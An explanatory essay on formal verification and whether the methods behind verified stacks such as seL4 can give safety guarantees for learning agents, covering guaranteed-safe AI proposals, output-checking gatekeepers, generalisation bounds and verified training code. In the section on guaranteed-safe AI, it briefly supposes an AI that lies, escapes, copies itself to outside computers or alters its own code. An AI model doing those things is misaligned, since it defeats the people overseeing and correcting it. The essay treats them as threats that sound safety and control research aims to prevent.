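# Can the methods behind verified software stacks be applied to learning agents?

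## What does a verified software stack prove, and what does it assume?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system behaves as its designers intend. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input the program could receive. Engineers write these proofs with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step against the rules of a logic and rejects any proof with a gap. A verified software stack is a system whose layers (application, operating system, compiler, processor) are linked by an unbroken chain of such proofs, from a short mathematical description at the top to running code, or even circuitry, at the bottom.

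Existing verified stacks consist of code that people wrote to do particular jobs. A learning agent, such as a robot controlled by a neural network or a language model that operates a computer, chooses its actions by a rule learned from data or experience. Some AI safety researchers want guarantees for these agents as strong as those for verified software. Whether the same methods can be applied depends on what the existing proofs establish and how much they assume.

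### Specification, refinement and trusted base

A specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours of a system are acceptable. A behaviour here means one complete record of what an outside observer could see, such as a sequence of key presses and the characters that appear in response. An implementation, the code that runs, refines the specification if every behaviour it could produce is one the specification accepts. It need not produce every acceptable behaviour, because a specification can leave a choice open for the programmer to settle in any of the permitted ways.

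Real systems are too complicated for a single leap from specification to code, so engineers put intermediate descriptions in between. Write A for the specification, B for a design and C for the code, and suppose someone has proved that

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(B) and behaviours(B) ⊆ behaviours(A).

Every behaviour of C is a behaviour of B, and every behaviour of B is a behaviour of A. So any property that holds of every behaviour of A (say, the door never opens without a valid card) also holds of every behaviour of C, and nobody has to prove it again for the code. The same reasoning works for a chain of any length. The people who prove one link don't need to know how others proved the next, as long as both proofs are about exactly the same B.

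The trusted base is everything a proof assumes without proving. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that it contains only the top layer of the stack, the bottom layer and the proof checker, because proofs cover the layers in between. If a stack has top layer A, middle layer B and bottom layer C, a mistake in B either makes one of the two proofs fail or has no effect on the relation between C and A. The proofs don't catch a mistake in A or a false belief about the machine on which C runs.

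### A lock in three layers

Suppose N threads (strands of a program that run side by side) share a printer, and a lock determines which of them may use it. A thread can request the lock, the lock can be granted to a waiting thread, and the holder can release it. An observer sees the sequence of requests, grants and releases. In each of the three descriptions of the lock below, a request has no effect if the thread already holds the lock or is waiting for it.

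- Description A has a current holder and a set of waiting threads. When nobody holds the lock, it may go to any member of the set.
- Description B has a holder and a queue. The lock goes to the thread at the front.
- Description C has a holder, an array with N slots and two whole numbers, *first* and *count*. A new request goes into slot (*first* + *count*) mod N and raises *count* by one. A grant takes the thread in slot *first*, moves *first* on by one (mod N) and lowers *count* by one.

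The key property is that no thread receives the lock while another holds it. The proof for A is short. In A, a thread receives the lock only when no thread holds it, and a held lock becomes free only when its holder releases it.

The usual way to prove that B refines A is forward simulation, which works step by step because there are infinitely many behaviours to list. The proof starts with a relation R between the states of the two descriptions, in this case "same holder, and A's set contains exactly the threads in B's queue". R holds at the start, when both are empty. The proof must then show that whenever R holds and B takes a step, A can take a step with the same visible effect, after which R holds again. For example, when B grants the lock to the thread at the front of its queue, that thread is also in A's set, so A can make the same choice. The thread is then removed from the set and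 from the front of the queue, but if it was in the queue twice, a copy remains there and R no longer holds. The proof therefore needs an invariant, which is a fact that stays true throughout the run. Here the invariant is that no thread appears in the queue twice.

The relation between C and B is that the queue equals the *count* threads that start at slot *first* and wrap around at the end of the array. A request that arrived when all N slots were full would overflow the queue and overwrite the oldest entry. The same invariant rules this out. There are N threads, none appears twice, and the requesting thread is not yet in the queue, so at most N − 1 slots are in use.

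Together, the two proofs establish that no two threads ever hold the lock at the same time in C, even though the argument for that property does not involve an array. C also inherits first-come, first-served ordering from B, a property that A lacks.

Refinement preserves properties that every behaviour of the specification has, but it can lose properties that require alternative behaviours to be possible. For example, any waiting thread might be next in A, but this is no longer true in B and C. Some confidentiality properties depend on such alternatives, because a secret is safe only if an outsider cannot tell which of several things happened. A lock that accepts requests and never grants any of them also refines A, because it never does anything that A forbids. To exclude such a lock, the specification must also require that something eventually happens.

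### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified system is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so one fault in it can undermine all the software that runs on it. People have tried to verify kernels since the 1970s, but the early successes were tiny. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that Kit, the first kernel whose program was directly verified, had about 300 lines of machine language for a virtual computer. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and it runs at close to the speed of the fastest kernels in its family. It is a microkernel, which means that its designers moved as much as possible out of the kernel. The survey notes that complex jobs such as memory management are therefore outside both the kernel and the proof.

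*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes three layers. The scheduler, the code that selects the next thread to run, shows how they differ. The abstract specification defines what each kernel operation does, down to the binary format of its arguments, but not how. Its scheduler picks any runnable thread, or else an idle thread that does nothing. A tool produces the executable specification by translating a prototype, written in the functional programming language Haskell, into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Its scheduler searches through queues in order of priority. The bottom layer is C code that the programmers wrote by hand for speed, with arrays and pointers in place of the queues. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. It then follows in one line that the C code refines the abstract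 specification.

Stating the theorem about C required a definition of what a C program means. That definition models memory as a function from addresses to bytes and builds C's types on top of it. The kernel had to be written in a subset of C that the definition could treat exactly, so programmers could not use pointers to local variables, calls through function pointers, or goto statements.

The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into research, tools and libraries. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day. Of the proof's steps, the one from the abstract to the executable specification took the most work, at eight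 person-years, and 80% of that effort went into invariants. The layers have more than 150 invariants between them, most of them interrelated and many far harder than the one about the queue. The invariants also affect how much work later changes take. Klein and his team could re-verify small local optimisations easily, but a new mechanism for replies between programs, which touched less than 5% of the code, broke assumptions throughout the kernel and took another person-year.

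In 2009 the chain of proofs stopped at the C code, so a bug in the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, could have made the running kernel violate what had been proved. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes two attempts to extend the chain. The first used CompCert, a C compiler that has itself been proved correct. The verified kernel crashed because its build scripts relied on behavior specific to GCC, the usual compiler, but this was easy to fix. The remaining problem was that CompCert's theorem applies only to code that strictly follows the C standard, and kernel programmers deliberately break the standard in places, for instance when they turn an integer into a memory address. The kernel proof and CompCert's proof therefore relied on different definitions of what C code means, so they did not connect.

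The team then checked GCC's output instead of proving GCC itself correct. A tool uses a formal model of the ARM processor to derive, by proof, the function that each stretch of machine code computes. *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2018) gives a small example in which a C function that averages two integers becomes three instructions (add, shift right by one bit, return), and the tool recovers the formula (i + j) >> 1. Automatic solvers then try to show that the recovered function refines the original C function. At a moderate level of compiler optimisation, this succeeded for every function the earlier proof had covered, except those that access hardware directly, which that proof had assumed to be correct. At the kernel's usual, higher level, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary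 code* (microkerneldude, 2021) reports the extension to 64-bit RISC-V processors, where the solvers face a far larger search. This approach still requires trusting the checking tool, but that tool is much smaller than a compiler.

### What the seL4 proofs leave to trust

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a public list of the conditions on which the theorems rest:

- The handwritten assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM, is correct.
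- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, free of tampering and within its operating conditions.
- The code that manages caches and address translation does its job and has no other effect on the kernel.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel and leaves it in a proper starting state.
- The kernel's own memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The team proved conditions that should ensure this, but Isabelle does not force that set of conditions to be complete.
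- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.
- For the confidentiality theorem alone, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. The team knows this to be false, since the model leaves out timing.

Trusting the proof also means assuming that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly. The project team considers both assumptions much safer than any in the list.

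Several of the listed items could be verified with more work, since other groups have verified assembly code and hardware management in their own systems. No proof can remove the assumption about hardware, because only measurement can show whether a physical chip matches its model, and the theorem no longer applies if a cosmic ray flips a bit. A careful team can still keep its assumptions weak. The seL4 proof allows most device operations to change the device's state in any way at all, so the theorem doesn't depend on knowing much about how devices behave. The record suggests that the team correctly separated what it had proved from what it had assumed. According to the project's account of its proofs, seL4 has had no functional defect in verified code since 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code.

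The specification at the top of the chain must also be trusted. Klein and his co-authors conceded in 2009 that such a proof only shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as its specification. But they argued that people can examine the abstract specification more easily, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation. The team later strengthened this defence by proving that the specification enforces integrity (no program changes data without authorisation) and confidentiality. Refinement preserves these particular properties, so they also hold for the code. The team estimated that this approach took at least ten times less effort than a direct proof about the code would have. Klein and colleagues judge that proof cannot fully settle whether the specification describes the right system, because "the right system" is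 an idea in someone's head and not a formal object.

### Stacks that reach the processor

Other projects have replaced the assumption of a correct processor with a proof about its design. Computational Logic Inc. described the first such stack in 1989, with a verified processor and compilers for two small languages, though one of its architects later judged the languages too simple for practical use. Lööw and colleagues joined CakeML, a functional language with a verified compiler, to Silver, a simple processor that they designed and verified. They proved a single theorem about a word-counting program running on Silver: if memory initially holds the right code and an input of up to about 5 megabytes, the circuit eventually halts with the correct count as its output, or stops early for lack of memory. A similar theorem covers the compiler running on Silver, where it takes about four hours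 to compile a one-line program that takes a few seconds on a modern chip. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, treated a light bulb controller's application, device drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor as one mathematical object. They proved adjacent layers against the same model of the interface between them, which exposes the common error of two teams working from slightly different assumptions. Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter (2020), in *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, had shown that the verified hardware also worked with ordinary software, and the verified software with ordinary hardware.

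Formal verification has been rare in industry because it takes so much labour, but the labour required is now falling fast. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel of 6,657 lines that was not designed for verification. The work took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of proof, roughly 240 for each line of code, or ten times the ratio for seL4. The theorem is about the kernel's compiled bytes, so the build tools need not be trusted, and it covers the boot code and assembly that the seL4 team had to assume were correct. It also extends to applications. If a user types a command to print "hello world", those words are the only output that can appear, apart from a list of permitted errors. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes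 an AI system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4.

Even when proofs are easy to produce, people still have to trust some assumptions and decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still trust the proof checker and their model of the machine. Their theorem limits what the system may output but doesn't require any output, so a kernel that never responds would satisfy it, like the lock that never grants a request. They therefore ran the kernel to confirm that it responds. They didn't need to read the 1.6 million lines because the proof checker had checked them, but they had to write a meaningful top-level statement, and they worked closely on the specifications between that statement and the machine model.

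### The parts of a learning agent

For the purposes of a chain of proofs, a warehouse robot that carries boxes and steers by a neural network has five parts.

The learning algorithm is ordinary code, written by people, that repeatedly adjusts a large collection of numbers, called weights, to bring the network's outputs closer to the ones its designers reward. A training run is one execution of that code with particular data and particular random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the examples. The run produces the final weights, which determine the motor command the network computes from each camera image. A small controller may have thousands of weights, and a large language model has hundreds of billions or more. Surrounding software reads the camera, carries out the network's arithmetic and passes the result to the motors. This software runs on an operating system and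 a processor. The environment is everything the robot acts on and everything that acts on it, including the floor, the shelves and the people who walk between them.

The seL4 team's methods apply most directly to the software surrounding the weights. One could prove, down to the binary, that the code computes exactly the function the weights define. But that theorem would hold for any weights, including weights that drive a robot into a wall, because the software treats the weights as data. The seL4 proof similarly holds regardless of what user programs do.

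Each new link that brings another part into the chain needs two things. First, the lower description needs an exact meaning, so that the set of behaviours to reason about is definite. The seL4 team had to construct one for C, and the failed join with CompCert showed that neighbouring proofs must also use the same meaning. Second, the upper description must contain a statement worth proving. Every description refines itself and also refines one that permits everything, but both proofs are trivial and useless. A useful upper description, such as "pick any runnable thread", rules out behaviour that somebody wants to prevent and is simple enough for a person to judge whether it rules out the right things.

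It is easy to define exactly what the weights compute, since a network is a long sequence of additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations. The difficulty is specifying what they should compute, because nobody has written down, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a person in the robot's path. For the environment, a requirement such as "the robot never hits anyone" is easy to state and plainly worth proving, but there is no formal definition of how floors and people behave. Any model of them therefore becomes part of the trusted base, as the processor model does for seL4.

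Training resembles compilation in that it turns something people wrote into something a machine runs. As with the check on GCC's output, it might be possible to verify the weights themselves without verifying the process that produced them. Retraining can change every weight at once, so the check would have to be easy to repeat, like the automatic check on GCC's output. However, that check compares the binary with a C program, and the training data can't replace that program because they specify the desired output only for the examples they contain, and the robot will encounter other images.

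A learning algorithm's code has an exact meaning, and mathematicians have proved theorems about what such algorithms achieve. But a theorem about learning in general may imply little about a particular robot on a particular floor. Which parts of a learning agent can provide both an exact meaning and a statement worth proving?

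## What do proponents of guaranteed-safe AI say can be proved, and about what?

People were calling for mathematical proof in AI safety before today's learning agents existed, and some of them were modest about what a proof would establish. Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) while he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued that no system can be "provably safe" in the strongest sense, because nobody can be certain that the formal requirements capture everything that matters or that the proof has no errors.

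Muehlhauser's main evidence came from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor a large number n, which mathematicians believe to be infeasible. Decrypting a message means finding a square root modulo n. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the owner of the key into decrypting a message the attacker chose. The attacker picks a number x and sends x² mod n, and the owner replies with a square root y. About half the time y is neither x nor −x, and then the greatest common divisor of x − y and n is a factor of n, which breaks the scheme. Rabin's theorem was correct, but its definition of an attack left out attackers who could obtain decryptions.

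Muehlhauser's example of a faulty proof was for a digital signature scheme from 2007. An error in the four-page argument went unnoticed, and other cryptographers broke the scheme two years later. A proof assistant would probably have caught that error, but it would not have caught Rivest's attack.

MIRI still regarded proof as necessary. Muehlhauser thought an advanced AI might work if somebody had proved it correct, and definitely would not work otherwise. But the proof he had in mind covered less than the AI's behaviour in the world. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, probably wanted proofs about an AI's internal structure. In 2005, for example, Yudkowsky had written of an AI that proves each rewrite of its own code correct. Muehlhauser added that engineers might verify only an agent's top control layer.

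### Proof as the only path

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was more confident. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), a page on his website Self-Aware Systems, describes proof as the best current technique for guaranteeing safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro went much further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which argues that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do at least as well as they can. They write that anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must impose those requirements and never run a version that doesn't provably obey them.

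Tegmark and Omohundro's plan builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program arrives with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification, and the computer that receives it checks the proof before running it. The computer's user doesn't need to trust the program's writer, even if that writer was a hostile AI. Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker only 300 lines long. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI would write the code and the proofs. The forecast that AI would soon take over the work of writing proofs has held up well, since AI agents have verified the xv6 kernel.

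The plan also covers hardware. "Provably compliant hardware" would run only code that has a suitable proof. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that controls a device, such as a drone or a DNA synthesiser, and checks a formal rule before each action. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that wants to release a deadly virus. Without the required proofs, design software would not produce the virus, data-centre chips would not run uncertified AI programs, synthesis machines would not make the DNA and drones would not take off.

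Their argument that no other approach is enough relies on Gödel's completeness theorem: if a statement is true in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find that way. Omohundro later cited the same theorem to argue that the approach is "not optional".

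For a computer in isolation, this reasoning is sound in principle. The computer has finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, so a property of those states either fails somewhere or has a proof, although the proof may be too long for anyone to find. The physical world is different because people have to choose the axioms that describe it. If the axioms for the warehouse robot don't specify how slippery the floor is, they allow a floor of ice, so there is no proof that the robot stops in time, even if the real floor is dry concrete on which it always does. A proof can therefore be missing just because the axioms are too weak. When there is a proof, it rules out violations only in situations that fit the axioms, and Rivest's attack on Rabin's scheme didn't fit them.

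### The 2024 framework

In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro, published a more general and more cautious proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches that aim to equip AI systems with high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees. Each approach has three parts:

- An environment model, which the paper calls a world model, describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
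- A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, open to inspection by others, that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the environment model.

The specification is separate from the reward that an agent learns to maximise. It might forbid an AI from copying itself to outside computers, communicating except through certain channels or changing its own source code. Most useful specifications concern outcomes, such as whether a robot hits somebody. But without an environment model, a specification can only relate the network's inputs to its outputs, such as pixels to motor commands.

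One way to write the guarantee is as an inequality. Let π be an action or plan that the AI proposes, and let S be the set of acceptable outcomes. Given π, the environment model M supplies a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. It supplies a set because the modellers may not know which probabilities are right. The verifier must then show that

P(outcome not in S) ≤ ε for every P in M(π),

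where ε is the level of risk that people have agreed to accept. If the model contains no probabilities and ε is zero, this becomes ordinary refinement.

Two of the paper's authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, discussed a self-driving car in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A neural network outputs a command to accelerate and turn the wheel by a certain amount. The environment model, built from Newtonian physics, predicts where the car and the objects around it will be over the next few moments. If the prediction stays within the specification, the car carries out the command, and otherwise it slows down or pulls over. Goldhaber added that even simple rules of the road are hard to specify. For example, a car should almost never cross a double yellow line, but it should cross one to avoid a person.

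Dalrymple and his co-authors grade each part for rigour, with environment models on a scale from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. Ammann explained that a higher grade gives more confidence but is usually harder to reach. She argued for environment models that people can audit, because experts can compare them with established science, whereas nobody knows how a model hidden inside a trained network will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

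When an outright proof of safety is out of reach, the framework accepts quantitative guarantees from verifiers of several grades, which Ammann describes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). At grades 8 and 9, the verifier proves a bound, such as a chance of at most 1% that a component's temperature will exceed 15°C while it operates. At grades 6 and 7, it proves only that a calculation would arrive at a correct bound if it ran for long enough. The figure at any particular moment could still be wrong, because the calculation may not yet have found some of the ways the system can fail. Ammann compares these guarantees with those in civil engineering. About a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, she says, whereas engineers today can put a precise figure on the risk of collapse under a stated load.

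The inequality has no term for how the AI arrived at π. The AI could be a large language model, a small controller or a program written by hand, and engineers would not need to understand how it works inside. It may have its own model of the world, but the verifier uses a separate one. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, realised only partway through the interview that the three parts are outside the AI and could be added to almost any system.

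The paper's wording adds to the confusion, because a certificate that "the AI satisfies the safety specification" sounds like a theorem about a trained network, and for a small enough network it could be one. Ammann, writing for herself and not her co-authors, states that the approach does not seek guarantees about large AI models. The three parts form a gate that the AI's proposals must pass through before they can affect the world.

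### Four different things to prove

Debates about "provably safe AI" often run together four claims, each of which would produce a different theorem about the warehouse robot:

- **The trained agent is safe.** For every image the camera could record, the network computes a command that meets the specification.
- **Each output is safe.** The command that the network has just proposed meets the specification.
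- **Verified code can replace the agent.** Engineers turn what the network has learned into an ordinary program, prove that the program meets the specification and run it in place of the network.
- **The surrounding system is safe.** Whatever the network commands, a locked gate keeps the robot out of the aisles where people walk.

None of these proponents expects to prove a large trained network safe directly. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models too messy for easy verification. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro notes that researchers can prove bounds on what simpler networks compute, but agrees that these methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

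Checking outputs has the widest support. Ammann and Goldhaber describe this approach, and Omohundro proposes a similar "gatekeeper" in his comment. The AI may compute in any way, but it must deliver a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper blocks any solution whose proof fails. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest in their 2023 paper that inscrutable AI systems could supply a safety proof for each action they recommend.

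The idea of replacing the network comes from Tegmark and Omohundro. They argue that neural networks are good at learning because small changes to the weights produce small, measurable changes in performance, which training uses to improve the network. This advantage disappears once training ends, so a conventional program that does the same job should run just as well. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, then used an automated tool to analyse it and write a Python program that did the same thing. They translated the program into Dafny, a language designed for verification, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The proof applies only to the program, which replaces the network. Such a proof requires an exact definition of the task, which exists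 for addition but not for recognising a person in a camera image.

Proofs about the systems around an AI can leave out the AI itself. Examples include Tegmark and Omohundro's contracts for drones and laboratories, and Ammann's proposal to rebuild the software of power grids and water supplies with proofs that it has no exploitable bugs. Ammann's proposal would protect these systems against human attackers as well as AI. A commenter on her post objected that better software security is welcome but isn't really an AI safety agenda. Others replied that it is, because a safe AI is of little use if somebody can steal a copy and use it for other purposes.

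### Which claims the sceptics attack

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that the weights of AI models are completely intractable to reason about. Ammann largely agrees but replies that the 2024 framework doesn't depend on doing so. In an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, another sceptic doubted that anyone could hand-build an interpretable environment model as smart as the AI. The reply was that AI could help build the model, which would need to predict only the variables that matter to the specification.

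In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that most advocates promise failure rates of zero. He takes his examples of strong claims from Tegmark and Omohundro, who do write in absolute terms. Tegmark, in his talk, describes the goal as making harm impossible under the laws of physics. The 2024 framework, however, allows a small but positive risk.

Omohundro has since described one of their examples more narrowly. In his comment on Ammann's post, he writes that a biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. That is a plausible theorem about a machine. He says he and Tegmark were not proposing to determine automatically which sequences are safe for people. But in their 2023 paper, they also envisaged design software that produces only what is "provably safe for humans".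 That is a claim about biology, and readers who criticised it were responding to something in the paper.

Proponents disagree about whether an AGI could be proved never to lie. Such a proof would need a formal specification of lying that covers anything the AGI might write. Ammann thinks natural language is too open for this and that her approach is not a promising way to build safe chatbots. She recommends it for well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains. Commenting on her post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates discuss only such domains when arguing that the work is feasible, but appeal to the dangers of AI in general when arguing that it is important. He added that the two arguments often come from different advocates.

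Hatfield-Dodds also has an objection that does apply to the 2024 framework. He said in his talk that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because somebody must still show that the environment model matches the real world.

These proposals focus on what an agent is or does after training. But one of the open problems that Tegmark and Omohundro list is how to prove that a system performed its learning correctly on specified data.

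## Can a learning algorithm be specified and its code verified?

The learning algorithm is the part of a learning agent that most resembles ordinary verified software. It has no obvious specification, however, because nobody knows before training what the finished network will compute. Theorems from learning theory, the mathematics of how well algorithms learn from data, instead describe how good the result will be for any data that meet certain conditions. A refinement chain could start from such a theorem and run down through the algorithm to its code, without requiring anyone to define a concept such as "person" in terms of pixels.

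### Two kinds of bound

Suppose the warehouse robot's network must decide whether a camera image contains a person. Let D be the probability distribution that supplies images with their correct labels. The network's true error is the probability that it misjudges a fresh image from D, and its measured error is the fraction it misjudges among m examples. A generalisation bound limits the difference between the two:

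P(true error > measured error + ε) ≤ d, for every D.

The probability comes from the random draw of the examples. We can use the inequality as a specification without knowing D. A learner meets it if doing well on the examples implies doing well on fresh images, except in a fraction d of draws.

A regret bound applies to a learner that acts while it learns. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. In each round the agent picks one action, or "arm", and sees a noisy reward for that arm only. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the regret over T rounds as

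Regret(T) = T r* − Σ r(aₜ),

where r* is the average reward of the best arm and r(aₜ) is the average reward of the arm picked in round t. If a proof shows that regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

UCB (upper confidence bound) is one algorithm with such a proof. It takes each arm's average reward so far, adds a margin that is larger for arms it has rarely tried, and picks the arm with the highest total. In 2002, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved that for two arms whose averages differ by Δ, with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most (8 ln T)/Δ plus a small constant. For Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, this bound is about 1,100, while an agent that picks at random has an expected regret of 50,000.

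The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, centres on bounds of this sort. She wants an algorithm whose regret is provably small across a very broad class of environments, where regret measures losses according to what the user wants. The bound would then serve as the safety claim, and it would apply to a correct implementation provided the code makes its random choices as the proof assumes.

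### How much data a bound needs

The simplest generalisation bound is for a finite class H of possible networks. Any network with a fixed number of weights, each stored in a fixed number of bits, belongs to such a class. For a single network chosen before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that true error exceeds measured error by more than ε to e^(−2ε²m). A learner, however, chooses its network after seeing the data, and it may choose one that was merely lucky on those examples. Adding up the chances for every network in H covers this possibility and gives a limit of |H| e^(−2ε²m). Setting that equal to d and solving for ε gives

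ε = √((ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / 2m).

A small controller with a thousand 16-bit weights has 2^16,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 11,090. With 60,000 independent examples and d = 0.01, the gap ε is about 0.30. If the controller misjudges 2% of its training images, the theorem guarantees only that it misjudges at most 32% of new ones. With a billion such weights, reducing the gap to 0.05 takes about 2.2 trillion independent examples. Large language models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), but tokens from the same document are far from independent.

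Engineers can get a much tighter figure by testing the finished network on examples not used in training. The sum over H then disappears, and 60,000 test images give a gap of 0.006 for a network of any size. But this figure applies only to the network tested, so engineers have to establish it again after every training run.

Compression can also shrink the gap. Before training, someone fixes a binary code that gives each network in H a description, such that no description is the beginning of another. Each network then gets a fraction 2^(−L) of d, where L is the length of its description in bits. These fractions add up to at most 1, so the total chance of failure is still at most d, and L ln 2 replaces ln|H| in the formula. If a network with a billion weights has a description of a million bits, a gap of 0.05 requires about 139 million examples.

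In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to obtain the first informative bounds for large language models. The models had close to a billion weights, and the compression was so severe that they produced poor text. A follow-up by Lotfi and others treated tokens, rather than whole documents, as data points. This allowed milder compression and extended the bounds to a model with 70 billion weights that people use in practice.

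These bounds limit the average error in predicting the next token. The earlier bounds apply to new documents drawn from the same source as the training documents. The token-level bounds are narrower because they apply only to new draws of the next token in contexts from the training text. Neither kind limits how often a model writes something false or what an agent does with the model's output.

A compression bound applies to the compressed network, which may not be the one in use. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) deals with this by comparing the network in use with a surrogate that has a good bound. The network in use can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree. If the surrogate errs on at most 5% of inputs and the two disagree on at most 3%, the network in use errs on at most 8%. Estimating the disagreement rate requires only unlabelled data, but the estimate needs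 an allowance for sampling error.

### Verified training code

During training, an algorithm repeatedly computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss, the score that training tries to lower. If the code computes the gradient wrongly, training may still run and even improve the network. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, observe that developers usually blame noisy data or a poor choice of model, so such bugs can survive indefinitely. They wrote a training system called Certigrad in the proof assistant Lean. Their main theorem is that the gradients it samples are right on average:

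E[sampled gradient] = gradient of E[loss].

The proof has layers, like seL4's. Selsam and his co-authors first verified a simple program that handles one weight at a time, then proved a faster program equivalent to it. The second proof exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code that stores and reuses intermediate results. The specification also had mistakes, because it was true only if certain functions could be differentiated and integrated. The team added those conditions and wrote a tool that proves them for particular models. On a model of handwritten digits, Certigrad's training worked as well as that of TensorFlow, a standard system, and took 7% longer per pass through the data.

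The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the computer uses floating-point numbers, which it rounds to a fixed number of digits. An unverified library called Eigen does the matrix arithmetic. The theorem also covers only the individual gradient. Selsam and colleagues did not prove that training converges or that the resulting network generalises.

MLCert, a 2019 system written in the proof assistant Coq, contains a machine-checked proof of the generalisation bound for finite hypothesis classes. Its developers applied the bound to networks with ten hidden units, trained on 240,000 examples to recognise digits, and allowed a one-in-a-billion chance that the bound would fail.

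| Weights | Accuracy on training data | Proved from training data | Proved from 40,000 separate test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 92.5% | at least 77% | at least 91% |
| 16-bit | 95.8% | at least 53% | at least 94% |

The network with 16-bit weights is more accurate, but its guarantee from the training data is weaker because the network comes from a much larger class.

The developers trained these networks in TensorFlow, which MLCert treats as an unknown function from data to weights. The theorem holds for any such function, since the sum over H includes every network the function could return. Even a broken learner that ignores the data and always returns the same weights satisfies the bound, because its measured error and true error will both be high. A chain that starts from this kind of generalisation bound therefore doesn't need verified learning code, though it does need a correct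 measurement of the error. For this reason, MLCert's trusted base includes the unverified scripts that transfer the weights and count the correct answers, and the assumption that the examples are independent.

Verifying the learner's code is still useful, because a correct gradient makes training more likely to reach a low error. It is necessary for guaranteeing a regret bound, because the bound depends on which actions the algorithm takes.

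### Verified planners and reinforcement learners

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. Most of its theory uses Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward n steps ahead multiplied by γⁿ for some γ below 1.

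*CertRL* (2020) proves in Coq that value iteration and policy iteration, two classic methods for solving an MDP, converge to an optimum. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) covers such methods in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used for seL4.

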